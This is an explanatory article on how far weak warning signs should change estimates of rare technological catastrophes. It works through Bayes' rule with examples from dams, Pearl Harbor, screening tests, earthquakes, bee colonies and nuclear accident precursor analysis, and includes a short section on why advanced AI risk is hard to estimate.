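# Weighing early weak signals of rare technological catastrophes

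## What weak signals, rare catastrophes and calibration are

A weak signal is an observation that is only somewhat more likely if a catastrophe is approaching than if it is not. For example, cloudy water seeping out at the foot of a dam can mean that water is eroding the dam from the inside, which is how some dams collapse, but rain can also cloud the water. Technological catastrophes, such as dam failures, reactor meltdowns and chemical plant explosions, are rare, and much of the evidence that precedes them consists of weak signals. These appear among many similar signs that mean nothing, and observers have to interpret them without knowing which are warnings.

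A dam inspector who treats every cloudy seep as the start of a collapse will repeatedly evacuate the valley below for nothing. One who stops looking after a hundred seeps have cleared up by themselves will have no trouble for years, but may then miss the warning of a collapse that destroys a town. Probability theory gives an exact rule for how far a sign like this should move an estimate of the risk, but the rule needs inputs that are hard to get for events that almost never happen.

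### Where the idea came from

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, gave the subject much of its vocabulary. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she asked why the Japanese attack on the US naval base in Hawaii in December 1941 surprised a government that could read top-secret Japanese codes. She answered by distinguishing signals from noise. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), an article excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), she defined a signal as a clue or piece of evidence that points to an adversary's action or the intention behind it. Noise is the background of irrelevant or inconsistent signs, including those that point the wrong way. Washington had evidence that Japan might strike Pearl Harbor. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, it also had evidence pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines,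 and earlier indications of an attack had acted like false alarms and lowered the country's guard.

Wohlstetter also observed that people forget the noise first, so the true signals stand out far more sharply in most histories of Pearl Harbor than they did in 1941. The same problem affects anyone trying to learn from past disasters, because investigators who list the warnings before an accident usually leave out the times the same warnings appeared and nothing followed.

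Igor Ansoff, one of the founders of strategic management, studied the same puzzle in business. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, started from the Arab oil embargo, which had caught many firms unprepared. Most of these firms had modern forecasting and planning systems, even though people commonly blamed a lack of such systems for the surprises that had hit companies one by one since the early 1950s. Ansoff (1980), in *Strategic issue management*, described two versions of a system for spotting important trends early, one for strong signals and one for weak ones. Both respond as signals come in, whereas ordinary planning follows a periodic schedule. *Preparation Not Prediction* (2026), an article on his legacy, stresses that Ansoff cared more about an organisation's readiness to detect and respond to change than about its ability to predict the future.

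Management writers have since described weak signals in dozens of ways. The narrow definition at the top is useful because one can attach numbers to it.

### The arithmetic of one faint sign

To return to the dam example with invented numbers, suppose that inspectors visit 100,000 dams, 100 of which will collapse within the year if nobody acts. The *base rate* is how often an event happens in a comparable class of cases, before anyone considers a new signal. Here it is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the inspectors find cloudy seepage at half of the dams that will collapse and at a tenth of the others.

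| | Cloudy seepage | No cloudy seepage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing dams | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sound dams | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,040 | 89,960 | 100,000 |

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the signal if the danger is real, divided by its probability if it is not. Here it is 50% divided by 10%, which is 5. A signal with a ratio of 1 would be worthless, since it would be equally likely either way. The *posterior probability* is the probability of the event after taking the signal into account. In the table, 50 of the 10,040 dams with cloudy seepage are failing, so the posterior probability is about 1 in 200.

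The odds form of Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer without a table:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true over the chance that it is not, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by 5 gives 5 to 999. As a probability that is 5/1,004, again about 1 in 200. The formula comes from writing Bayes' rule twice:

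P(danger | signal) = P(signal | danger) × P(danger) / P(signal)

P(no danger | signal) = P(signal | no danger) × P(no danger) / P(signal)

Dividing the first line by the second makes P(signal) cancel, and what remains is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

The seep has made a collapse five times as probable, but a collapse is still very improbable. An observation would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to raise this base rate to an even chance. Several weak signals together can raise the probability much more than one can, provided they do not all stem from the same cause. In the column without seepage, a dam has a 50 in 89,960 chance of failing, or about 1 in 1,800, so the absence of a sign is also evidence, though weak evidence in this case.

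A *false alarm* is a warning that is not followed by the event, and a *miss* is an event that happens without a warning. If the inspectors warn at every cloudy seep and nobody acts on the warnings, they will give 9,990 false alarms and 50 correct warnings, and miss 50 events. If they warned less readily, they would give fewer false alarms but miss more events.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, calculated how much the warnings before Pearl Harbor should have changed the probability of an attack there. They gave each of six possible targets of the Japanese carrier force a prior probability, based on their reading of documents from the time. They then updated on two observations: the diplomatic breakdown of 24 November and a report that two Japanese task forces were forming. The probability of an attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor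 lies, rose from 6.2% to 9.5%. This change in the odds gives a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so the two observations together were a weak signal for Oahu. The probability of an attack on Manila Bay in the Philippines rose from 55.3% to 85.5%.

After 26 November, American stations intercepted no more radio traffic that they could attribute to the carriers. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the probability of such silence, given a working station, at 0.8 if the carriers were in home waters or the open Pacific. They put it at 0.2 near the Mandates, the Japanese-held islands where US analysts expected heavy radio traffic. The silence was therefore four times as likely in either of the first two locations as near the Mandates, but a single day of it did not help distinguish a fleet in port from one crossing the ocean. Ten days of silence did raise their estimate of the probability that the fleet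 was heading for Oahu, because a fleet bound for Manila Bay, which was closer, would soon have reached waters where silence was less likely. Naval intelligence concluded on 1 December that the carriers were still in home waters. Meanwhile, analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines were reporting that they had no indications of fleet movement. They may have meant only that they did not know, and Blum and Paté-Cornell call the wording misleading.

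The prior can also be wrong. An Army analysis of July 1941 listed places Japan might try to seize and did not mention Hawaii, while other memos warned only that the Japanese might act "unpredictably". Leaving a possibility off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted by SKMurphy, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a tendency among planners to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Nobody had thought hard about an attack on Hawaii, so it looked strange and therefore unlikely.

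### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 500 events a 1% chance and about five happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 50 happen, the forecaster's probabilities were far too low. A single outcome is weak evidence about calibration. The attack on Pearl Harbor would not have refuted an analyst who, in November 1941, gave a 9.5% chance of an attack on Oahu, since events with that probability happen about one time in ten.

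Calibration is also not enough. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 plants will have a serious accident this year. A forecaster who gives every plant a 1 in 1,000 chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which plants to inspect. These forecasts lack *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose a second forecaster gives 600 plants a 1% chance each and the other 9,400 about 1 in 2,350. If six accidents happen in the first group and four in the second, this forecaster is as well calibrated as the first forecaster and far more useful for choosing which plants to inspect.

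Forecasts can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Someone who gave those same 600 plants a 40% chance each, and all the others 5%, would rank the groups correctly but greatly exaggerate the danger in both. An inspector could use that ranking to decide where to go first, but a government could not use the probabilities to decide whether to close a plant. Scoring rules combine calibration and discrimination into a single score, but with ten accidents in 10,000 cases, any such score is based on very few events.

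### Calibrated attention

*Calibrated attention* means putting effort into investigating a danger in proportion to how probable it is, how bad it would be, and how much more could be learned. A posterior probability alone is not enough to determine that effort.

The dam with cloudy seepage has a 1 in 200 chance of failing. If a collapse would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is five lives. That far outweighs a day of an engineer's time, but the day is well spent only if the engineer can learn more about whether the dam will fail. Suppose a test gives the right answer 95% of the time, for failing and sound dams alike, and its errors are unrelated to what clouds the water. A bad result multiplies the odds of failure by 19, which raises the estimate to about 9% and makes a strong case for lowering the reservoir. A good result divides the odds by 19, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in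 3,800 and is a good reason to end the inspection. A test no better than a coin flip would leave the estimate at 1 in 200, so the day would be wasted however many people lived downstream.

Evacuating the valley because of cloudy water alone would be alarm, and ignoring the water because 199 in 200 such seeps come to nothing would be dismissal. Both skip the easy step of finding out more. Calibrated attention depends on the possible harm and the tests available, so it isn't a fixed midpoint between the two. When the possible harm is minor and no useful test is available, the right amount of effort may be close to none.

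Severity can also outweigh a large gap in probability. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's reconstruction, Manila Bay was a much more likely target than Oahu, yet they calculated that an alert for Oahu was justified on 2 December, when the chance of an attack there was still too small to show on their chart. They had assigned a loss of 1 to an unwarned strike on Oahu and a loss of 0.00001 to an alert. Every half-day, the analyst in their model could also choose to wait for the next signal, but waiting made sense only while enough time remained to respond, which they assumed to be two days for Oahu.

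These figures are the exercise's weak point. Blum and Paté-Cornell say there is only the slightest evidence that officials in 1941 held such values, and they chose the figures knowing the outcome. The exercise illustrates well how severity affects the calculation, but it gives little reason to think that better arithmetic would have saved the fleet.

### Why advanced AI is a hard case

Every part of this scheme is hard to apply to artificial intelligence. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries people most, but the history is short, so the absence of such catastrophes is compatible with either a negligible risk or a serious one.

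The likelihood ratio is even harder to estimate for AI. The dam inspectors could estimate both halves of it because some dams had failed. With AI, observers can record how often a worrying sign appears in systems that have so far done no great harm, but not how often it appears before a catastrophe. Even the first frequency is uncertain as a measure of safe systems, because a system that has done no harm yet may still be unsafe.

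Engineers can pool decades of experience with dams because old and new dams are much alike. But developers replace AI systems quickly, so a sign that meant little in one generation may mean something else in the next, and a forecaster who did well on older systems may not do well on newer ones.

Nathaniel Cooke's introduction to academic risk research for forecasters lists the conditions that make it especially hard to say anything useful about the future. The events may be unprecedented, poorly defined, or unlikely but high-impact, the domain may be complex, and experts may disagree. An AI catastrophe arguably meets all of these conditions. According to Cooke, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) have been extremely successful on yes-or-no questions over short periods, but show less promise on loosely defined questions that resolve more than a few years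 ahead.

Cooke is also wary of the best-known numbers for existential risk, such as the astronomer Martin Rees's one in two and the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six, which, like many published estimates, come with little or no account of method. Some researchers defend Ord's figures as useful to an order of magnitude, and others regard them as mostly guesses that look scientific. The critics have a point about the false precision, but someone who declines to give a number still has to decide whether a sign is worth looking into, and that decision implies a rough estimate. Qualitative methods such as scenario planning avoid the false precision, but Cooke acknowledges that they yield few concrete predictions, so it is hard to tell the good ones from the bad.

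In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose choosing the warning signs in advance. Experts would map the causal paths by which AI might make transformative progress and use the map to identify "canaries", early warning signs that such progress is under way. This would address one of the problems Wohlstetter described, because the experts would commit to a sign before anyone knew what followed it. But they would still have to judge the sign's likelihood ratio without having seen any case of what it is meant to warn about.

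## How much one or several weak signals should change an estimate

Warnings often arrive in groups. To combine several signals, one can apply Bayes' rule to each in turn, using the posterior odds after the first as the prior odds for the second:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Two signals with likelihood ratios of 5 and 3 together multiply the odds of danger by 15 if they are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among dangerous cases, seeing one signal makes the other no more or less likely, and the same holds among safe cases. The two signals still tend to appear together overall, because danger makes both more likely.

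### Two tests for a rare trait

Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, pose this puzzle. One newborn in a hundred has a certain genetic trait, and hospitals screen for it with two conditionally independent tests. Of the newborns who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, as do 20% of those who test positive on test B. How likely is a newborn who tests positive on both to have the trait?

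The answer is 98.3%. To derive it, let s be the base rate, and let a and b be the shares of positives on each test who have the trait. For a single test, Bayes' rule gives

a/(1 − a) = s/(1 − s) × LR_A

and likewise for B. For a newborn who is positive on both, with probability π of having the trait,

π/(1 − π) = s/(1 − s) × LR_A × LR_B

Solving the single-test equations for the two ratios and substituting them gives

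π/(1 − π) = (1 − s)/s × a/(1 − a) × b/(1 − b)

Both percentages already include the base rate, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. The factor (1 − s)/s removes the extra count. With the numbers in the puzzle, the odds are 99 × 7/3 × 1/4 = 57.75, which is a probability of 98.3%.

The answer is easier to believe when one counts newborns. Take 100,000 of them and suppose that each test detects 80% of those with the trait. (Other detection rates give the same final percentage.)

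| | With the trait | Without it | Share with the trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All newborns | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Positive on A | 800 | 343 | 70% |
| Positive on B | 800 | 3,200 | 20% |
| Positive on both | 640 | 11 | 98.3% |

Test B wrongly flags only about 3% of the newborns without the trait, so it clears nearly all of the 343 whom test A wrongly flagged.

Positive results on both tests are strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 231 for test A and about 25 for test B. Piccione and Rubinstein misleadingly call them weak signals. They look weak only because the trait is so rare that a positive result on B still leaves it improbable. If 20% of all newborns had the trait, a positive result on B would not change the estimate, and the answer to the puzzle would be 70%, from test A alone.

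Experts usually state a probability for a rare catastrophe without stating the likelihood ratio of their evidence. Suppose that two investigators both start from a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, study separate evidence, and each conclude that the chance is 1 in 100. Each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 101, so the two bodies of evidence together raise the probability to just over 50%. If both had read the same incident report, 1 in 100 would be right. A decision-maker cannot tell which situation applies from the two final probabilities alone.

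### How people combine two signals

Piccione and Rubinstein put versions of the puzzle to students registered with laboratories at New York University and the University of East Anglia. Each student answered one of five questions. The first question kept the 70% and 20% but described the trait as present in "a very small proportion" of newborns. It also explained conditional independence in everyday language. Piccione and Rubinstein counted any answer of at least 91% as correct, which allows for a base rate as high as 5%. These are the rules that the 93 answers to the first question matched:

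| Rule | Answer it gives | Share of students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the two percentages | 14% | 14% |
| Average them | 45% | 20% |
| Take the larger | 70% | 14% |
| One minus the product of the two error rates | 76% | 4% |
| Bayes' rule | 91% or more | 3% |

In all, about 80% of the students gave an answer no higher than 70%, as if a positive result on test B added nothing or even counted against the trait. Just 1% answered correctly in a version with tests of 80% and 60%, and 1% did in a version about students taking courses. A fourth question asked for estimates for two newborns at once. About 60% of the 92 respondents used the same simple rule for both, which suggests that they were following a method and not just guessing. None of them was right. The fifth question set the base rate at 20%, and 17% gave the correct answer of 70%, though some may have just taken the larger number.

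The survey has limits. The students earned nothing extra for accuracy, and half of them answered the first question in under two minutes. In the version published in 2026, Piccione and Rubinstein say that payment would probably affect the results and that they are not trying to estimate how common each rule is in any wider population. Still, 3% of 93 is about three people, and the answer also surprised many of Piccione and Rubinstein's colleagues, including some who work with probability.

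They also worked out how a jury would vote if its members averaged their estimates. Two jurors start with a 10% belief in a defendant's guilt, and each receives a private clue that is right 90% of the time. One clue pointing to guilt raises the probability to 50%, and two raise it to 90%. Conviction requires both votes, and each juror wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 8/9. A juror's vote matters only when the other juror votes guilty, so each should consider what both clues imply together. Jurors who use Bayes' rule can each vote according to their own clue, which convicts 81% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. Jurors who average two estimates of 50% get 50%, which is below the threshold, so they never convict anyone. In a second model, people form opinions by averaging a private clue with the view of someone they meet, and the population's opinions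 never settle on the truth.

Piccione and Rubinstein do not present either model as realistic. But a safety committee that averaged its members' estimates would make the same mistake as the jurors, and could fail to act on two separate warnings that together justified action.

### Ten signals that really are weak

Suppose that a sign appears in 20% of cases that end in catastrophe and 10% of cases that don't. Its likelihood ratio is 2, far below that of either test for the trait. Starting from a base rate of 1 in 10,000, independent signs of this kind raise the probability as follows:

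| Independent signs | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 313 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 62% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99% |

The first few signs barely raise the probability in absolute terms, and someone who judged each one separately would dismiss them all. Logarithms make the total easier to follow by turning multiplication into addition. On a base-2 logarithmic scale of the odds, each of these signs adds one point, and a base rate of 1 in 10,000 starts about 13.3 points below an even chance, so it takes 14 signs to pass 50%. A positive result on test A adds nearly eight points by itself.

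Now suppose that all ten signs are reports of a single observation. The odds double only once, so the probability is 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, instead of 9%. The estimate therefore depends on how many independent observations the reports describe.

### Signals that share a source

Most real cases fall between these extremes. The general rule, which needs no assumption of independence, is

LR(both signals) = LR(first) × LR(second, given the first)

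Suppose that one observer reports the sign and nine others then file reports of their own. Each of the nine copies the first report half the time and otherwise makes a separate observation, and nobody can tell which reports are copies. If the danger is real, the chance that a given follower reports the sign is 50% plus half of 20%, or 60%. If there is no danger, it is 50% plus half of 10%, or 55%. Each additional report therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 60/55, or about 1.09. Ten reports in agreement multiply the odds by only 4.4, raising the probability to about 1 in 2,300, whereas ten separate observations in agreement would have multiplied the odds by about 1,000.

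This can happen even if the observers don't copy each other. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied evidence with a small chance of a hidden failure that affects every observation. In one example, a police line-up, they assumed from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses to a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

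If the witnesses were fully independent, ten identifications would multiply the odds of guilt by roughly 800,000. With the 1% chance that the line-up was biased, and even starting odds of guilt, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 58% with ten. Ten honest witnesses to a fair line-up would rarely all agree, so their unanimity is mostly evidence that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues mention a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant whom the judges condemned unanimously went free.

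For a rare catastrophe, the limit on the strength of the evidence matters more than its decline after the peak. Unanimous witnesses can reach a combined likelihood ratio of at most about 15 here, which would raise a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 660. Checking whether the line-up was fair can raise the ratio past this limit, but collecting more signals of the same kind cannot. Similarly, several AI systems that misbehave alike may amount to one signal if a single flaw in a shared training method caused them all to misbehave.

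The example assumes that the failure is all or nothing, but Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others. They also show, with a different example, that if the faulty test still provides a little information, confidence drops and then rises again as results accumulate.

Signals can also be stronger when considered together. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, describes a witness whose story would clear the defendant but is odd enough to sound invented, and a second, independent witness who tells the same story. Each account makes the other more credible, because two liars would be very unlikely to invent the same odd story separately. This reasoning works only if the witnesses had no chance to confer.

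People seem to judge poorly when signals may be correlated and too much agreement can mislead. In experiments on this problem reported in *Too Good to Be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2026), participants performed poorly overall, and groups were about as accurate as individuals.

### Selective reports and missing signs

A signal also loses value when someone has chosen it from a larger set. Suppose an analyst looks for 20 independent signs, each with the same 20% and 10% frequencies as before, and announces that she has found one. She had a 99% chance of finding at least one if the danger is real, and an 88% chance if it is not. Her announcement therefore has a ratio of about 1.13, although the sign would have a ratio of 2 if it were the only one she had looked for.

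Her silence would have been much more informative, because finding nothing in 20 attempts would have cut the odds of danger by a factor of about ten. Silence from someone who wants to reassure means something different. In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) analyse a persuader who can show an audience a piece of verifiable evidence or withhold it. If the audience reasons by Bayes' rule, the persuader reveals only evidence that moves beliefs in the desired direction. The audience knows this, so it takes silence to mean either that the evidence was unfavourable or that there was none. So if a company publishes its good safety results but says nothing about a particular test, that is some evidence that the test went badly, unless the company probably never ran it.

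Someone who counts the signs that appeared must also count those that could have appeared and didn't. The absence of one of these signs has a ratio of 80% to 90%, or 0.89. That is close to 1, but many absences add up. Here is what ten signs are worth when people were watching for different numbers of them:

| Signs watched for | Signs seen | Combined ratio | Probability, from 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
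| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 50 | 10 | 9.2 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.026 | 1 in 390,000 |

In the last row, ten signs out of a hundred is what one would expect if there were no danger, so the ten "warnings" are reassuring. Readers therefore can't weigh a list of ten alarming incidents without some idea of how many places its compiler looked. Cremer and Whittlestone's proposal to choose warning signs for AI in advance would help, because a fixed list lets readers count the signs that did not appear.

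### Warnings before disasters and disasters after warnings

All of these calculations need likelihood ratios, which people often try to get from past disasters. Studying those disasters shows how often a warning came first, which is the probability of the signal given the disaster. Someone who has just seen the signal needs the probability of the disaster given the signal. Confusing these two probabilities is called the error of the *transposed conditional*.

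A warning sign can precede many disasters and still rarely be followed by one, as earthquakes show. According to the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ*, foreshocks preceded about half of California's biggest earthquakes. Yet only about 6% of earthquakes there turn out to be foreshocks, and nobody can tell which ones until a larger earthquake follows. The US Geological Survey puts the chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%. A serious earthquake is even less likely after a small tremor. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (1985) put the probability of a main shock of magnitude 5 or more at less than 1% after an earthquake of magnitude 3, and about 6.5% after one of magnitude 5.

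The prosecutor's fallacy is the error of mistaking a small chance that a random innocent person would match a description for a small chance that a person who matches is innocent. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a Californian case in which a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. The chance that a person who matched was innocent could still be large, because a city of millions might contain several people who fit.

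Boettiger and Hastings argued that ecologists were making a related mistake with sudden collapses, such as the death of a coral reef. As a system approaches a tipping point, it tends to recover more slowly from disturbances, so its measurements vary more (higher *variance*) and each one is more like the last (higher *autocorrelation*). Researchers had tested these two indicators on historical collapses, but some systems collapse by chance, without having moved closer to a tipping point.

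To see what the indicators would show in such cases, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population under constant conditions. The population normally returned to a healthy size but died out if it fell below a threshold. In 266 of 1,000 runs, it collapsed by chance. Just before many of these collapses, the indicators showed stronger upward trends than in the other runs. A population that dies out by chance has to fall quickly, through a series of declines that looks like a trend. Anyone who studied only the collapsed populations would wrongly conclude that the indicators had detected a growing danger.

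Boettiger and Hastings argue that the warnings were misleading even though these populations did collapse. At the time of the forecast, a collapse was still unlikely because a strong pull towards the healthy size remained. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any large chance deviation can produce the same misleading pattern, whether or not a collapse follows.

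The remedy is to record the signal in cases that survive as well as in those that fail. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, did this using 2018 data from ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Researchers had left five colonies infested with parasitic mites and treated the other five. Four of the untreated colonies collapsed, and the other six survived. Sensors inside the hives recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November.

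Variance and autocorrelation often rose over time, especially in the infested hives, as one would expect near a tipping point, but similar trends appeared in healthy hives. Proverbio and colleagues scored how well each indicator separated the two groups using the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. On the 20-minute data, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. The best indicator was a fall in average temperature, at 0.66. These scores are very uncertain because the study had only ten colonies, and it cannot establish that the indicators are useless for bees in general.

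Proverbio and colleagues also chose an alarm threshold for the fall in average temperature and checked when each hive crossed it for at least five days in a row. In the 20-minute data, all ten hives did. An alarm at some point in the season was therefore equally common in colonies that died and colonies that lived, so its likelihood ratio was 1, although its timing may carry some information. With daily averages, all six surviving colonies triggered the alarm, but only two of the four that collapsed did. If the researchers had put sensors only in the four hives that collapsed, the 20-minute data would have shown an alarm in all of them, and the indicator would have seemed to be a reliable warning of collapse.

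## Estimating the chance of an event that has never happened

The calculations so far assumed a base rate, such as 1 in 1,000 for the dams. Engineers can check that figure by counting past collapses. When an event has never happened, they have to estimate the base rate from other evidence, such as the length of time without an accident or the record of smaller failures that could combine to cause one.

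### Years without an accident

Suppose that a type of chemical plant has run for 300 plant-years (the years of operation of all the plants added together) without an explosion. If the chance of an explosion is p in each plant-year and the years are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The *rule of three* finds the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. For n trials:

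(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 300 plant-years, the result is a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100, though the true risk may be far lower.

Laplace's rule gives an estimate instead of a bound. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that, before any trials, every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After s events in n trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is then

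(s + 1)/(n + 2)

If there have been no explosions in 300 plant-years, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 302 chance of an explosion in the next plant-year. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to Laplace's assumption, gives 1 in 602. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 2, which is absurd for an explosion, so the rule is useful only when the record is long enough to outweigh the assumption.

A clean record also gives limited reassurance about the future. If p is at the upper bound, the chance of at least one explosion in the next 300 plant-years is 95%. Under Laplace's rule, it is about 50%. Counting days instead of years barely changes these figures, because it multiplies both past and future trials by 365. Both rules also assume that the trials are alike. If the 300 plant-years came from 300 new plants running for a year each, they would provide no evidence about corrosion that takes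 20 years to develop.

### Choosing what to count

A *reference class* is the set of cases that someone counts as comparable. Here are three that an inspector might choose for a new plant, with invented numbers:

| Reference class | Plant-years | Explosions | Laplace's rule, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants of the same design | 20 | 0 | 1 in 22 |
| Plants using the same process | 600 | 0 | 1 in 602 |
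| All chemical plants | 30,000 | 12 | 1 in 2,308 |

The three estimates differ by a factor of about 100, although all of them follow from correct counts. Plants of the same design are the most similar, but they have so few plant-years that Laplace's starting assumption mostly determines the answer. The full set of chemical plants provides plenty of data, but many of those plants may handle nothing explosive.

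No formula can determine which reference class is right. A sensible inspector might start from the 1 in 2,308 and then ask what makes this plant more or less dangerous than most, without treating the 1 in 22 as evidence that the design is bad. If the rates from plausible classes still differ by a factor of 100, the inspector should give the base rate as a range.

### How incidents reveal the risk of a meltdown

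A reactor meltdown usually takes several failures at once, and many of those failures happen often enough to count separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies such failures in its *accident precursor analysis*. A *precursor* is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident. For each precursor, analysts estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already failed.

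Analysts can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident that has never happened by modeling how the plant could fail. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as the loss of the pumps that supply water to the steam generators, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees break the failure of a system down into failures of its parts. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the event tree gives the chance of that sequence of events.

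For example, suppose a plant loses its main feedwater pumps about once a year. Core damage follows only if the backup pumps also fail (a 1 in 1,000 chance) and the operators then fail to cool the core some other way (a 1 in 50 chance). Each loss of the main pumps therefore has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing core damage. One day the main pumps stop, the backup pumps fail to start, and the operators save the core. An analyst sets the probability of backup failure to 1 and reruns the model, which gives a 1 in 50 chance of core damage, called the *conditional core damage probability* of the incident.

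Sometimes a test reveals a fault before any disturbance occurs. If the backup pumps were broken for a month while the main pumps ran normally, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the risk over that month. One month in twelve, times 1 in 50, is about 1 in 600. The calculation counts such an incident as a partial failure, although people often find its safe ending reassuring.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, screens 100 to 200 incident reports from plants each year and eliminates about 85% of them. An analyst then tries a simple calculation with cautious assumptions on each remaining report, which is often enough to rule it out. If it isn't, the analyst alters the model of that plant to match the incident. The analyst initially leaves out any repairs or recovery by the crew,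 then considers what the crew could have done. Other analysts and the plant's operator review the result.

An incident generally counts as a precursor if the resulting probability of core damage is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and as a significant precursor at 10⁻³. The precursor threshold can be higher when a disturbance has occurred. In March 2024, a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a conditional core damage probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, below that plant's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire was not a precursor. The NRC gives a probability of 0.4 for core damage from a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while checking for air leaks with a candle. That fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor.

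### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a feedwater valve. The water level in a steam generator fell, and a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC lists the incident at 10⁻³. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes the reactor as nearly identical to Three Mile Island 2 in Pennsylvania.

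Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, Three Mile Island 2 lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, the operators at times could not understand the reactor's condition. Cooling water gradually drained away and the core partly melted, though the accident injured nobody.

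Davis-Besse alone was a weak signal, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage. But the NRC lists 28 significant precursors between June 1973 and January 1979, and their probabilities add up to about 0.9. On these figures, we would expect roughly one case of core damage in under six years. The Browns Ferry fire and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California account for 0.7 of the total. Another of the 28 happened at Three Mile Island 2, where different relief valves were slow to close 11 months before the accident.

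Nobody could have added up these numbers in 1978, because analysts produced them later, when they knew about the accident. A review group had recommended this kind of analysis that year, but the precursor study did not begin until 1979. An advisory committee of the NRC also invited outside groups to analyse the Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco incidents. None supplied a probabilistic analysis, so the committee asked three of its own fellows for one.

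Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reported the study's first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. From these they estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year (about 1 in 590 to 1 in 220). Three Mile Island accounted for about half the estimate. In the preface, the director of the centre that did the work asked whether anyone could say that such an accident was due once every 4 years or once every 100. He suggested that the estimate could be two to three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

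In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used precursors to estimate the frequency of core damage, mainly at second-generation Western reactors. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island, and a recent frequency similar to estimates from the plants' own risk models.

In 2024, US plants filed 165 reports, and the NRC identified ten precursors, two of them still provisional. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the total risk from those 74, so a simple count of incidents doesn't show how concentrated the risk was. One more serious incident could have changed the total risk considerably. Despite the low count, precursors involving emergency diesel generators equalled their three-year record.

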